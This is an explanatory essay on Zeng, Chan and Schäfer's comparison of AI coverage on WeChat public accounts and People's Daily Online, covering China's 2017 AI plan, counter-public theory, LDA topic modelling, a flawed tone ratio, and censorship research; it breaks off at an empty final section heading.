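# Chinese public discussion of AI on WeChat and People's Daily Online: the study by Zeng, Chan and Schäfer

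## What the study asked and why it compared WeChat with People's Daily

Artificial intelligence became a prominent public subject in China in the late 2010s, when the government announced its aim of making the country a global AI power. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020) asked whether articles on WeChat, the country's most popular social media platform, challenged the official view of AI. They expected that the articles would, but when they compared about 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018, they found that AI coverage on WeChat closely resembled coverage on People's Daily Online, the news site of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. On WeChat, as on People's Daily Online, companies and government bodies dominated the coverage, and most articles focused on AI's economic potential. The coverage was strongly positive and included little critical debate.

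When the paper came out, Jing Zeng and Mike S. Schäfer worked at the University of Zurich, and Chung-hong Chan worked at the Mannheim Centre for European Social Research. The journal *Information, Communication & Society* published the paper online on 12 June 2020 and in an issue in 2022. Citations dated 2020 and 2022 therefore refer to the same text, and its evidence ends in 2018.

### The official AI dream

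The "dreams" of the title recall Chinese political language. In October 2017 President Xi Jinping repeated to the Party's congress his dream of China as a science and technology superpower, and Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, described AI as integral to that goal. The official AI narrative is how the government and the party media describe AI and its future. Its fullest statement from these years is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) is an English version.

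The plan has three steps. By 2020 Chinese AI should keep pace with the most advanced countries. By 2025 some of it should lead the world, and AI should be the main force behind industrial upgrading. By 2030 China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The planners wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, and related industries to be worth 1, 5 and 10 trillion. Ding calculated that the 2020 target required the core industry to grow tenfold in three years, and judged economic benefit to be the main immediate motive for the effort.

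Besides promoting growth, the plan presents AI as a field of international competition and as an aid to an ageing society, hospitals, courts and city services. It also assigns AI an "irreplaceable" role in keeping society stable, through systems that would detect shifts in the mood of groups and give early warning. It lists lost jobs, violations of privacy, and strain on the law and international norms as dangers, and calls for a first set of AI laws and ethical rules by 2025. A WeChat article that raises concerns about jobs or privacy therefore does not necessarily contradict the government.

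Two of the plan's tasks concern the public directly. One is popular science, for which schools should introduce AI courses, companies and research institutes should open facilities to visitors, and scientists should help explain the field. The other is "public opinion guidance", the Party's term for steering what media and users discuss. The planners want traditional and new media, which would include WeChat, to spread word of progress in AI quickly so that its healthy development becomes a consensus across society. They also want timely guidance when social or legal problems arise. The state therefore openly aimed, in the second half of the study's period, to produce the agreement that the three researchers later measured.

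State media quickly repeated this message. Two days after the release, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, had called the plan a major step towards global leadership in science and technology.

Before July 2017, as Ding points out, the government had already tied AI to its "Internet Plus" programme, begun in 2015, and issued a three-year AI plan in 2016. Ministries, local governments, private companies and university laboratories also pursued their own interests in developing AI. This matters for the comparison with WeChat because a technology company had its own commercial reasons to praise AI, and could sound like the government without taking instructions from it.

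### The two outlets

The study uses People's Daily Online to measure the official AI narrative. The choice is easy to defend because its parent newspaper exists to convey the leadership's positions, and it still does so on AI. China Media Project described a front page of 17 August 2026 that paired a column on AI's benefits for people in China with one on China's contribution to AI in the rest of the world. A single outlet can show the version of the narrative that the Party's central newspaper presents to the public, but not the differences among ministries and provinces that Ding describes.

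WeChat, owned by the technology company Tencent, combines private messaging with a social network, payment and other services. The study covers only its public accounts, where people and organisations publish articles to subscribers. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, report around 8.5 million such accounts, many with several million subscribers, and more than 1.2 billion monthly WeChat users in China in 2020. Articles range from a few lines to the length of an academic paper, but Zeng and colleagues note that most look like news stories or long blog posts.

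Companies, media outlets, government bodies, universities and individual experts run public accounts alongside private individuals. On AI, professionals write far more than the general public. Among 395 opinion articles on AI ethics that Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected from public accounts, researchers wrote 47.1 per cent, media outlets 18.2 per cent and people or organisations in the technology industry 18 per cent. Members of the general public wrote 6.3 per cent, about as many as party media and government-affiliated organisations (6.1 per cent). Tencent's own research institute ran the most prolific account. These shares may not hold for the 140,000 articles, because they come from a narrower topic and a period that runs to the end of 2020, but they give an idea of who writes on public accounts.

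In this study, "public discussion on WeChat" means discussion that takes place in public. It excludes private chats and is not the same as the opinions of the Chinese public, which would require a survey to measure. Summaries of the study tend to miss this distinction. For example, Zhao, in *Computational Approaches to Studies on Contemporary China*, presents the study as research on how "the Chinese public" discuss AI.

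### Public sphere and counter-public sphere

The researchers took their theoretical terms from a debate that began in West Germany. Habermas (1974), in *The Public Sphere*, an encyclopedia article first published in German in 1964, defined the public sphere as the part of social life in which something close to public opinion can form. He set strict conditions: every citizen has access, people are free to assemble and publish, and they discuss matters of general interest. They act neither as business people handling private affairs nor as officials under state orders. The state is outside the public sphere, whose task is to criticise and control the state.

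Neither outlet meets that standard. People's Daily Online belongs to the ruling party, and many WeChat public accounts belong to companies that sell AI. Researchers on China have mostly responded by defining the public sphere more loosely. Rauchfleisch and Schäfer, in a 2015 article on the microblogging platform Weibo, review several of these looser definitions, including one that treats Chinese public spheres as places of expression, social interaction and protest more than of rational debate. In this looser sense, a public sphere is any space where people discuss matters of common concern and form opinions on them, so WeChat can qualify.

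The idea of a counter-public sphere came from critics who thought Habermas had looked only at the educated, property-owning middle class. *New media, counter publicity and the public sphere* (Downey and Fenton, 2003) traces the objection to a 1972 book by Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge. An extract from that book, *The Proletarian Public Sphere as a Historical Counterconcept* (Kluge and Negt, 2016), describes a workers' public sphere that results from exclusion and oppression and takes outward form in workers' associations, housing estates and trade unions. A passage on the site of the art collective Chto Delat shows that Negt and Kluge also looked for the wider potential for a "counterpublic sphere" in the contradictions of advanced capitalist societies.

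Feminist political theorists later gave the term "counter-public sphere" the meaning that most media researchers now use. Groups excluded from the dominant discussion, such as women, workers and ethnic minorities, have repeatedly built parallel arenas where they work out opposing accounts of who they are and what they need. The feminist movement in the United States built one from its own journals, bookshops and conferences, where it developed terms such as "sexism" and "date rape". Members use such an arena both to withdraw and regroup and to address the wider public. A counter-public sphere therefore requires people excluded from the main discussion, a place where they meet, and views that oppose the dominant ones, so a few dissenting articles are not enough.

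### Why the authors expected WeChat to disagree

Zeng and colleagues present the challenge to official views on WeChat as something they assumed. The reasoning behind it can be set out in three steps:

1. Online spaces in China have sometimes hosted open criticism, for instance of air pollution and other environmental damage.
2. WeChat is a space of this kind.
3. Official views of AI should therefore meet with challenge on WeChat.

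The theory of counter-publics lends this some general support. Downey and Fenton quote the view that a dominant public sphere almost inevitably produces its opposite. They also report that Habermas came to accept that popular culture had done more than passively echo the dominant culture.

The evidence from China came in part from earlier work by Rauchfleisch and Schäfer, who had found that censorship on Weibo, though very effective in some cases, did not shut down every open debate. They distinguished seven kinds of public sphere on the platform. Thematic public spheres, where AI would fit most naturally, form around lasting common concerns such as pollution or food safety. Short-term ones form around unexpected events, and local ones deal with problems below the national level. In encoded public spheres, users disguise their words to get past the censors, and in "meta" public spheres they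 argue about censorship itself. Another kind discusses politics abroad, often in relation to China, and the last depends on smartphones, on which users could still reach deleted posts.

In 2018 Megvii, a Chinese AI start-up, drew wide criticism on Weibo for a video demonstrating a system that would monitor pupils' faces and emotions at school. According to Mao and Shi-Kupfer, the Ministry of Education later said it intended to regulate AI in education. Chinese internet users could evidently object to an AI product during the years the study covers, and officials could respond.

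The second step is weak because nearly all of this evidence comes from Weibo, where short posts travel quickly among strangers. In their 2015 article, Rauchfleisch and Schäfer themselves described WeChat, which they called by its Chinese name, Weixin, as a personal messenger with limited capacity to reach mass audiences. Group chats then held at most 40 users, and celebrities could post only once a day on their public profiles. WeChat has since grown a great deal, and millions of public accounts reach large audiences, but reach alone does not produce debate. For *Which Social Media Facilitate Online Public Opinion in China*, Stockmann and Luo interviewed technology professionals at Tencent, Weibo and Baidu. They attributed the differences between platforms to their structure, above all how much interaction they allow, and to the motives of the companies behind them. A public account sends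 finished articles to subscribers, so it works more like a magazine than like an open argument on Weibo.

The choice of topic is another reason to doubt that a counter-public would form on WeChat. Pollution and unsafe food had already harmed people who could describe what had happened to them, while for many readers between 2015 and 2018 AI was still mostly a promise. If a counter-public grows out of exclusion, researchers, technology firms and trade media are unlikely to found one, since the AI dream had a place for all of them. Workers whose jobs a machine might take, or pupils in front of Megvii's cameras, would fit the theory better, but few of them run public accounts about AI. Expecting a counter-public was reasonable for Chinese social media in general but less so for public accounts about AI, which makes the result less surprising than Zeng, Chan and Schäfer found it.

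### What would have counted as contest, and what as echo

The study uses People's Daily Online as a baseline for the official AI narrative, to see whether WeChat articles depart from it, in which direction and by how much. Enthusiastic WeChat articles would mean little on their own, since new technology gets friendly coverage in many countries. The study compares who speaks in the articles, how positive they are, and which frames they use. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects over others.

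| | Contest | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Critics, independent experts and ordinary users have a large part on WeChat | Companies and government bodies lead on both outlets |
| Frames | WeChat gives clearly more room to social and ethical risks | Economic potential leads on both |
| Tone | WeChat is clearly more negative | WeChat is about as positive as People's Daily Online, or more so |

None of these signs is reliable by itself. Tencent's research institute, which is part of the industry, published many articles on the ethical problems of AI. A gloomy article may also be loyal. The State Council's own 2017 plan states that China lacks major original results in basic theory, high-end chips and talent, so a WeChat author who lamented the same gap would make the tone more negative while agreeing with it. Conversely, users who disguise criticism to get past the censors may write sentences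 that look like praise, and a program that counts positive words would count them as favourable. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, found that satire, one such disguise, was prominent among ordinary users who discussed AI ethics on Weibo. The case for contest would have been strongest if all three signs had appeared together, with new speakers raising risks that the official outlet passed over, and in a less favourable tone.

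## How the articles were collected, sorted and scored

Zeng and colleagues combined qualitative analysis with computer programs because reading all 140,000 articles would take more than 11,000 hours, at five minutes each. The programs only count words, so the results depend on decisions the researchers made beforehand, such as how many topics to look for and which words to treat as praise.

### Collecting the articles

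WeChat makes it hard for outsiders to download articles from public accounts in bulk. Researchers commonly get round this by collecting the articles automatically through Sogou, a Chinese search engine that gives access to past articles from public accounts, but Sogou's algorithms influence which articles they find. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite Zeng, Chan and Schäfer's study as an example of this method. They used it themselves, searching from a newly registered account to avoid personalised results, but acknowledge that they could not assess the algorithms' influence or be sure that their collection was complete and unbiased.

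Search terms can also bias a collection. Mao and Shi-Kupfer point out, about their own work, that a search for "AI" misses some discussions of particular applications, such as facial recognition or recommendation algorithms. Such a search would find a larger share of the promotion than of the complaints, because a company that sells classroom cameras will probably use the words "artificial intelligence", while a parent who complains about them may never do so.

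Duplicate articles are another difficulty. *Applying LDA topic modeling in communication research*, a methods guide by Maier, Waldherr and colleagues that the study cites, describes a collection of 186,557 web pages on food safety, of which only 87,692 were marked as unique. If fifty public accounts repost one People's Daily story and researchers keep every copy, WeChat will resemble the official outlet partly because it contains that outlet's articles. If they keep only one, they lose the fact that fifty accounts chose to spread the story. Either choice is defensible, depending on the question researchers want to answer.

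How censorship affects the WeChat collection depends on when the researchers saved the articles. A search made months or years after publication would miss deleted posts, while a program that saves articles soon after they appear can capture some of them before they are deleted. The study's reference list includes a 2018 conference paper by K. W. Fu on collecting public-account articles in roughly this way, through the mobile app. But Wang and Fan, of the WeChatscope project at the University of Hong Kong, describe a system that their team built only in 2017, when the first two years of the study's period had already passed.

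In 2018 WeChatscope tracked more than 4,000 public accounts that covered daily news and checked which of their articles later disappeared. Roughly 11,000 of more than 1.04 million articles did, or about 1 per cent. For most of these, WeChat displayed a notice that the publisher had deleted the article, which Wang and Fan connect with self-censorship. A loss of this size would hardly change Zeng, Chan and Schäfer's result. For example, if 5 per cent of 100,000 surviving articles were critical of AI, and another 1,000 articles had disappeared, all of them critical, the true figure would be 5.9 per cent.

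This calculation leaves out articles that were never published. Wang and Fan explain that most Chinese platforms use keyword filters to block sensitive posts before publication, and that their system cannot detect the blocked posts. Authors may also decide not to write critical articles. AI is not among the ten most sensitive topics that WeChatscope listed for 2018. However, the list includes American sanctions against the telecoms company ZTE and the birth of the first gene-edited baby, so technology could become sensitive when it involved foreign policy or scandal. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) describes many censored WeChat posts about government policy and news, particularly corruption, though its sample was not random. An article attacking the state's AI plan would have been at greater risk of censorship than one expressing general worries about robots.

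### Finding topics

Written Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words before it can count them. The study cites jiebaR, a software package for this task. Zeng and colleagues then removed stop words (words such as "of" and "the", which reveal little about content), along with words that occur in very few articles ("sparse terms") or in very many ("dense terms"). Roughly half of the vocabulary in a typical collection occurs only once, and removing these words makes the calculation faster and more stable.

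Dropping rare words can also remove the vocabulary of a small debate. In their own example, Maier and colleagues deleted every word that occurred in fewer than 0.5 per cent of documents. In a collection of 140,000 articles, that limit would remove any word found in fewer than 700. For example, a new expression for a particular harm that appeared in 300 critical articles would be lost before the analysis began.

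The researchers sorted the remaining text with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds topics without being given them in advance. In LDA, a topic is a list of all the words in the collection, each with a probability. The words "investment", "market" and "start-up" might be likely in one topic, and "privacy", "face" and "camera" in another. LDA treats each article as a mixture of topics and assumes that each word was produced by drawing a topic from that mixture, then drawing a word from that topic. People don't write this way, but the assumption lets a program work backwards from the words to the topics that would best explain them.

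In a common version of the procedure, the program first assigns each word in every article to a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are already frequent in the same article and topics to which the same word is often assigned elsewhere. Words that tend to occur together gradually end up in the same topic. The program produces two tables. The first gives the probability of each word in each topic, and researchers use the most likely words to name the topic. The second gives the topic shares (theta), the estimated proportion of each article that belongs to each topic. An article's topic shares add up to 1.

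LDA ignores word order. "AI will create jobs and not destroy them" and "AI will destroy jobs and not create them" contain the same words, so LDA treats them as identical.

The researchers have to choose three settings themselves:

| Setting | What it controls | Values in the study |
|---|---|---|
| k | The number of topics | 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 |
| Alpha | How evenly an article's words spread over the topics | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 |
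| Beta | How evenly a topic's probability spreads over the vocabulary | 1/k, so 0.1 for 10 topics and 0.0125 for 80 |

With too few topics, LDA lumps different subjects together, and with too many it produces topics that people cannot tell apart. Alpha in effect adds a small number of imaginary words to every topic in every article. The usual estimate of a topic's share is the number of the article's words in that topic plus alpha, divided by the article's total number of words plus k times alpha, where k is the number of topics. For example, suppose a model has 50 topics and assigns all 100 words of an article to one of them. If alpha is 1, that topic's share is 101/150, or 0.67, and the other 49 topics split the remaining 0.33 even though none of the words belong to them. If alpha is 0.005, the topic's share is 0.998. A high alpha can therefore make short articles look more mixed than they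 are.

Eight values of k and seven of alpha give 56 combinations. For each k, Zeng and colleagues kept the model with the best topic coherence, a measure of how often a topic's most likely words occur in the same articles. This left eight candidates. Coherence is a sensible criterion because it agrees fairly well with people's judgement of whether a topic makes sense. Perplexity is an older and more common measure of how well a model predicts unseen articles, but it often disagrees with that judgement. In one test that Maier and colleagues describe, people tried to spot a word that did not belong in a topic, and the models with better perplexity sometimes did worse.

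Coherence does not measure whether a model separates the subjects a study is about. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to narrow down the candidate models, then examining those that remain with the research question in mind. They also recommend running the same model several times, because its random start can lead to different topics. In their review of 20 communication research publications that used LDA, few had tested whether the same topics appeared in repeated runs.

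### From topics to frames

Zeng and colleagues called topics without a recognisable subject "boilerplate", because they reflect general features of language use. They grouped the other topics into frames. An article's share for a frame is the sum of its shares for the topics in that frame. For example, if the economic frame contains three topics, and a hypothetical article has shares of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20 for them, its economic frame share is 0.65. The remaining 0.35 belongs to other frames and to boilerplate.

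Grouping topics into frames requires judgement. Suppose the most likely words in a topic are "driverless", "car", "road", "test" and "safety". One researcher might assign it to an economic frame because it concerns a new industry, and another to the socio-ethical frame because it concerns danger to the public. If the topic's average share is 0.04 and the socio-ethical frame's other topics total 0.06, assigning the topic to that frame raises the frame's share to 0.10.

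A topic also differs from a frame. The media scholar Robert Entman, whose definition Mao and Shi-Kupfer adopt, says that a frame promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. LDA only identifies shared vocabulary, so an article that praises facial recognition for catching criminals and one that condemns it for watching everyone may have very similar topic shares despite their opposite frames. Researchers usually check whether a topic's label fits by reading the articles with the highest shares for that topic.

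An average socio-ethical share of 0.10 could mean that ten articles in every hundred discuss only ethics, or that all hundred spend a tenth of their words on it. The first would suggest a separate group of critical authors, as the theory of counter-publics predicts, while the second might reflect only a customary paragraph about risks at the end of each article. Boilerplate also complicates the comparison between outlets. If 40 per cent of the words on one outlet are boilerplate, a socio-ethical share of 0.06 is 10 per cent of the words with a recognisable subject, compared with 6 per cent on an outlet without boilerplate.

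A rare theme may not form its own topic, so a frame can be present in the articles even if no topic belongs to it. If 50 of 10,000 articles are about privacy and the model has 20 topics, each topic has to account for the equivalent of 500 articles on average. The model will usually explain more of the text by splitting a large theme, such as investment, into two topics than by using one for privacy. The words in the privacy articles then end up in a neighbouring topic, perhaps one on security technology, and count towards that topic's frame. With 80 topics, the average falls to 125 articles, and privacy has a better chance of forming its own topic.

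Zeng and colleagues also seem to have fitted a separate model for each outlet. They give no average socio-ethical share for People's Daily Online because they identified no prevalent topic of that kind there, whereas a joint model would have given every article at least a tiny share of every topic. Separate models suit outlets with different vocabularies and prevent the larger collection from determining the topics of the smaller one. But they also mean that the "economic frame" consists of different topics on WeChat and People's Daily Online, so comparing it across the two outlets depends entirely on the researchers' judgement.

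To interpret changes over time, the researchers drew up a timeline of important Chinese AI policies from government documents. Comparing topics with outside events is an accepted way to check topic labels. For example, the label "government policy" would be more credible if that topic grew sharply when the State Council released its AI plan in July 2017. The timeline is less useful for topics unconnected to a dated policy, such as many ethical concerns.

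### Scoring tone

The tone ratio, which the paper calls RR, is the number of positive words in an article divided by the number of negative words plus one:

tone ratio = positive words / (negative words + 1)

Its name comes from epidemiology, the field in which Chan trained, where a risk ratio compares how common an illness is in two groups. Zeng and colleagues compared how common positive and negative words are in an article. Both proportions have the same denominator, so the ratio simplifies to the number of positive words divided by the number of negative words. They added one to the negative count to avoid dividing by zero when an article has no negative words.

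This small correction has side effects, as some invented articles show:

| Invented article | Positive words | Negative words | Tone ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and fairly favourable | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Ten times as long, equally favourable | 40 | 20 | 1.90 |
| Short and balanced | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Long and balanced | 50 | 50 | 0.98 |
| Company announcement | 30 | 0 | 30.00 |
| Wholly negative | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
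| No tone words | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

A longer article gets a higher score than a shorter one with the same balance of positive and negative words, unless it has no positive words. If one outlet's articles are longer on average, that outlet will look more positive even if its authors are no more enthusiastic. A neutral technical note also gets the same score as a wholly negative article. Adding one to the count of positive words as well would have given the neutral note a score of 1 and the negative article 0.08.

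The scale is also lopsided, because negative articles cannot score below 0 while favourable ones have no upper limit. Suppose a group contains the company announcement and nine articles that each have 5 positive and 9 negative words. Each of the nine scores 0.5, but the average of all ten is 3.45, which makes a mostly negative group look strongly enthusiastic. The median, the score in the middle of the ranking, would be 0.5.

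Even a better formula would depend on its word list. In *What's the Tone?* (2020, cited by Zeng and colleagues in its 2019 online version), Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues tested five ready-made tools on Dutch economic news that people had also coded by hand. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the alpha in LDA), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common standard, values below 0.667 are too low for even tentative conclusions. The human coders reached 0.80 for headlines and 0.69 for full articles. The best tool reached 0.35 for full articles, and the tools agreed with one another no better. Economic news should have been an easy case, since nearly everyone regards unemployment as bad and growth as good.

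Boukes and colleagues concluded that researchers always need to check such tools by hand for the language, subject and kind of text they are studying. Chan, a member of the WeChat team, also studied this problem. At a conference in Amsterdam in July 2019, Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues presented *Using ‘off-the-shelf’ sentiment dictionaries without revalidation* (2019), which describes an experiment on "p-hacking", or trying out analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

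The Dutch results do not invalidate a study of this size, because mistakes about single articles can cancel out in an average over thousands. Boukes and colleagues found that accuracy could rise to acceptable levels when they combined articles. But mistakes cancel out only when they go in both directions. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence contains the word for "intelligent", so a general word list that counted this word as praise would register praise in nearly every article. A report that AI can detect cancer or prevent fraud is good news about AI, but such a list might score it as negative because of the words "cancer" and "fraud".

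Errors of this kind weaken the claim that coverage was strongly positive more than they weaken the comparison between the outlets. If the word list inflates the score by the same amount on WeChat and on People's Daily Online, the difference between them is still correct. That difference would be wrong if the outlets differ in style, for example because official articles use more set phrases about "healthy development" that a program counts as positive.

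## What the study found and what could explain it

Zeng and colleagues called AI coverage on WeChat and People's Daily Online "surprisingly similar". Companies and government agencies dominated both outlets, which could mean that they wrote many of the articles or that other authors wrote about and quoted them. Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) take the finding to be about who was quoted. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, their study of German news, lists the WeChat study among several in which business figures predominate as spokespeople.

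Zeng, Chan and Schäfer used six frames: economic, educational, entertainment, political, scientific and socio-ethical. Most of the discussion on both outlets concerned AI's economic potential. The researchers also found strongly positive evaluations and little critical debate. This tone is better evidence that WeChat authors agreed with the government than the economic focus is, because an economic article can still be gloomy, for instance about start-ups that lose money.

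### Risk

The outlets did differ on risk. People's Daily Online had no prevalent topic in the socio-ethical frame, so the topics in that frame must have come from WeChat. The researchers had expected a difference in this direction, but it was too small to change their overall judgement.

Discussion of risk on WeChat was not necessarily aimed at the government, whose AI plan acknowledges some of the dangers. The paper's endnotes name three institutions as examples: the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning in Britain, and the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. An article about warnings from such institutions could introduce Chinese readers to a foreign debate without criticising any Chinese company or ministry.

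Official media did criticise AI, even though such criticism was not a prevalent topic. In 2017 a People's Daily commentator attacked Toutiao, a popular news app, because a "robot" chose what people read solely to attract attention. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* describes the attack as surprising, given how upbeat the government had been about AI. It also mentions a friend of the writer who liked Toutiao because it filtered out state media, which suggests why a Party newspaper might object to the algorithm. A WeChat author who condemned Toutiao in the same terms would have been both critical of AI and in line with the Party.

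### From similarity to echo

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, interpret the similarity between WeChat and People's Daily Online as a top-down pattern that follows the government's goals. That is a causal claim, as is calling WeChat an echo of the official narrative, and similarity alone can't establish it. The two would also look alike if People's Daily Online had followed WeChat, or if a company had sent both the same press release.

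To show that WeChat authors were echoing People's Daily Online, researchers would need to find that they took up themes after it did or reused its wording, and that authors without ties to the state did so too. A rise in policy articles after July 2017 would not be enough, because any journalist would have covered a national AI plan as news.

### Censorship and self-censorship

Censors might have removed the criticism that would have set WeChat apart. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, ran the first large experiment on what Chinese censors remove. According to a project summary of the same title from PDEL, a research lab at the University of California, San Diego, assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts. They randomly assigned different types of post to the accounts, so that differences in what got through would reflect what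 the posts said rather than who posted them. The researchers also set up their own social media site, with help from Chinese firms, to supplement what confidential sources had told them.

According to the summary of King's talk *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, sites routinely published criticism of the state, its leaders and their policies. Censors were much more likely to remove posts that might lead to collective action, even when those posts supported the state. So an article arguing that facial recognition invades privacy would usually stay up, while a call for parents to gather outside a school with classroom cameras would not. Most criticism of AI doesn't call for protest, so deletion probably explains little of its scarcity. The low deletion rate that WeChatscope measured in 2018 also supports this conclusion.

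The rule may have been less clear-cut on WeChat, and it may have changed after 2014. For *Why the everyday is essential*, De Kloet and Poell (2026) interviewed 15 WeChat users in the Beijing region. One woman, whom they call Xiao, remembered an article about the coarse short videos that young people in the countryside were posting. It disappeared within a day or two, after users had shared it more than 100,000 times, though nothing in her description suggests that it called for action.

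Such cases make it hard for authors to know what is safe. Another interviewee, Gao, did not dare to repost sensitive material because "you never know". King and colleagues' experiment could not measure this self-censorship, since it could only test posts that someone had submitted. Self-censorship may be stronger among the organisations that write most about AI, because a company or magazine that has spent years building up subscribers has more to lose than someone with a throwaway account.

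Something besides self-censorship must have made the coverage strongly positive. Self-censorship can explain why criticism is missing, but it explains praise poorly, because an author who is afraid to attack the government's AI policy can write a neutral article or write about something else.

### Officials and companies as authors

Part of the similarity may arise because the government also publishes on WeChat. Lu and Pan (2020), in *Capturing Clicks*, report that there were roughly 140,000 government accounts in June 2019 and that the average user in China followed 2.3 of them. That is less than 1 per cent of the more than 20 million public accounts set up by 2018, but they can be very active. Lu and Pan collected 197,303 posts that 213 city governments published in the year to 25 May 2019, or about 2.5 a day for each account.

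City governments are unlikely to have written much of the AI coverage, however. Lu and Pan sorted the titles of these posts into 30 topics and could label 29, none of which was about AI. The largest topics concerned local government activities, recognition from higher authorities and welfare policies. Lu and Pan classed 48 per cent of the topics as propaganda, meaning messages intended to shape people's political views and behaviour. AI may have come up more often on the accounts of ministries and national state media, which they did not study.

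Lu and Pan's fieldwork is more useful for working out who imitates whom. They spent three months with the teams that ran government accounts in four places. Superiors judged these teams by views and likes, and one office displayed on its wall the 13 titles that had passed 100,000 views in 2018. Propaganda departments invited specialists from companies such as Tencent to teach the teams online marketing. In a three-month comparison, 67 per cent of government titles used clickbait, compared with 78 per cent of titles from three popular commercial and celebrity accounts. Officials on WeChat were learning to write like businesses, not the other way round. They also had a reason to use excited language, because titles with hyperbolic words such as "unprecedented" drew about 8 per cent more views.

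Companies have their own commercial reasons to praise AI, which makes them a likelier source of the similarity than city governments. Researchers could test this directly with the 140,000 articles by excluding accounts that belong to government bodies, state media outlets or AI companies, then comparing the rest with People's Daily Online. If the remaining articles were clearly more critical, the study would mainly have recorded officials and companies repeating on WeChat what they say elsewhere. If the remaining articles were still similar to People's Daily Online, account ownership could not explain the similarity.

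### Public enthusiasm

WeChat authors may also have praised AI because they and their readers liked it. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* cites a Stanford study in which 84 per cent of respondents in China were excited about AI, compared with 38 per cent in the United States. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast in about a million social media discussions of chatbots and voice assistants from 2017 to 2023. Weibo users generally expressed positive emotions, while Twitter users were ambivalent.

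Enthusiasm on this scale makes it implausible that censorship alone produced the favourable tone. But people may have become enthusiastic through reading years of glowing coverage. The Stanford figure also describes a later public, which had used generative AI, so it cannot be assumed to match opinion in 2015. Enthusiasm also had limits. The Ideas Letter reports growing pessimism among the young, mixed with a fear of becoming obsolete. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]* is a translation of a later Chinese article in which a humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers makes fun of AI failures.

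Public enthusiasm is least helpful in explaining who dominated the coverage. Ordinary people who are excited about a technology tend to write about what they do with it, and have less reason to discuss industrial policy and investment or to quote company executives and government agencies. The prominence of these actors fits better with coverage written by professionals who depend on companies and officials for their material.

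### The same slant in Germany and Britain

Media in democracies also treat AI mainly as a business story. Kieslich and colleagues adapted the WeChat study's frames to 4,968 articles about AI that German outlets published between 2018 and 2021. They dropped the educational frame because they found no topic for it, renamed the entertainment frame "arts and culture", and separated science from technology. Seven of their 25 topics were economic and made up about 32 per cent of the text, while three were about ethics and society and made up about 10 per cent.

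The economic emphasis was strongest in specialist computer media, which concentrated on new products. These media are probably the best German counterpart to WeChat accounts about AI, which professionals often run for readers interested in technology. Kieslich and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Fischer and Puschmann of more than 16,000 German articles and blog posts from 2005 to 2020, in which business topics made up 42.5 per cent. For Britain, they cite *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 report by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, as evidence that coverage was mainly economic and tended to stress benefits.

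One possible reason, according to research that Kieslich and colleagues cite, is that technology journalists rely heavily on press releases and public relations, and often see it as their job to teach readers about new products. Both habits can arise without a ruling party's influence. If authors on WeChat and at People's Daily Online worked from the same company announcements, their articles would have the same speakers, the same economic emphasis and much of the same optimism.

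This is the most convincing explanation for most of the similarity, because it accounts for both the praise and the prominence of companies. It does not explain why People's Daily Online had no prevalent socio-ethical topic, while ethics and society received a modest but steady share of German coverage. German newspapers also had no reason to fear writing about police use of AI. Self-censorship better explains the lack of criticism of the Chinese state's own systems, such as those meant to detect shifts in the public mood. The German comparison is also incomplete, because Kieslich and colleagues measured topics and relied on other studies for the claim that coverage was positive.

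### What people say in private chats

Chinese users may have discussed AI differently where they were not writing for subscribers. De Kloet and Poell did their fieldwork between 2016 and 2018, within the period of the WeChat study, and followed four group chats for six months each. The members were table tennis players (most of them retired), Tsinghua University alumni, people the state had sent to the countryside during the Cultural Revolution, and health activists.

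The table tennis players criticised Chinese politics constantly. One called the Party's leaders "eternal emperors" who drank the people's blood. More often, someone followed a critical remark with a joke or a change of subject, a pattern that de Kloet and Poell call "discursive derailment". This makes criticism harder for censors to notice, and would also make it harder to detect with a program that counts words. A researcher who had only the public articles would not have learned that these retired men held such views.

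Yet De Kloet and Poell do not include AI in their list of sensitive subjects that came up in the chats, among them air quality, food safety, internet safety and Beijing house prices. In the exchange that comes closest, a Tsinghua graduate shared the news that China had beaten the West in a science and technology index. Another member saw no reason for excitement and thought it normal for Chinese technology to lead the world. On technology, at least these two graduates sounded rather like People's Daily. Four groups that the researchers found through a local scholar's network cannot represent WeChat's users, but they are a reason not to assume that private talk about AI was more critical than public articles.

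Private chats also became less free during these years. Government rules issued in September 2017 made group chat administrators liable for unlawful messages, and interviewees told de Kloet and Poell that members then began to warn each other to avoid sensitive topics. Censors can also block individual messages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a user who joked to a colleague about President Xi's reference to immortality. The message vanished from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

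Even an outspoken private group would only partly serve as a counter-public sphere, because its members would lose the protection of privacy if they took their views to the wider public.

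## Whether other samples and later years show the same picture

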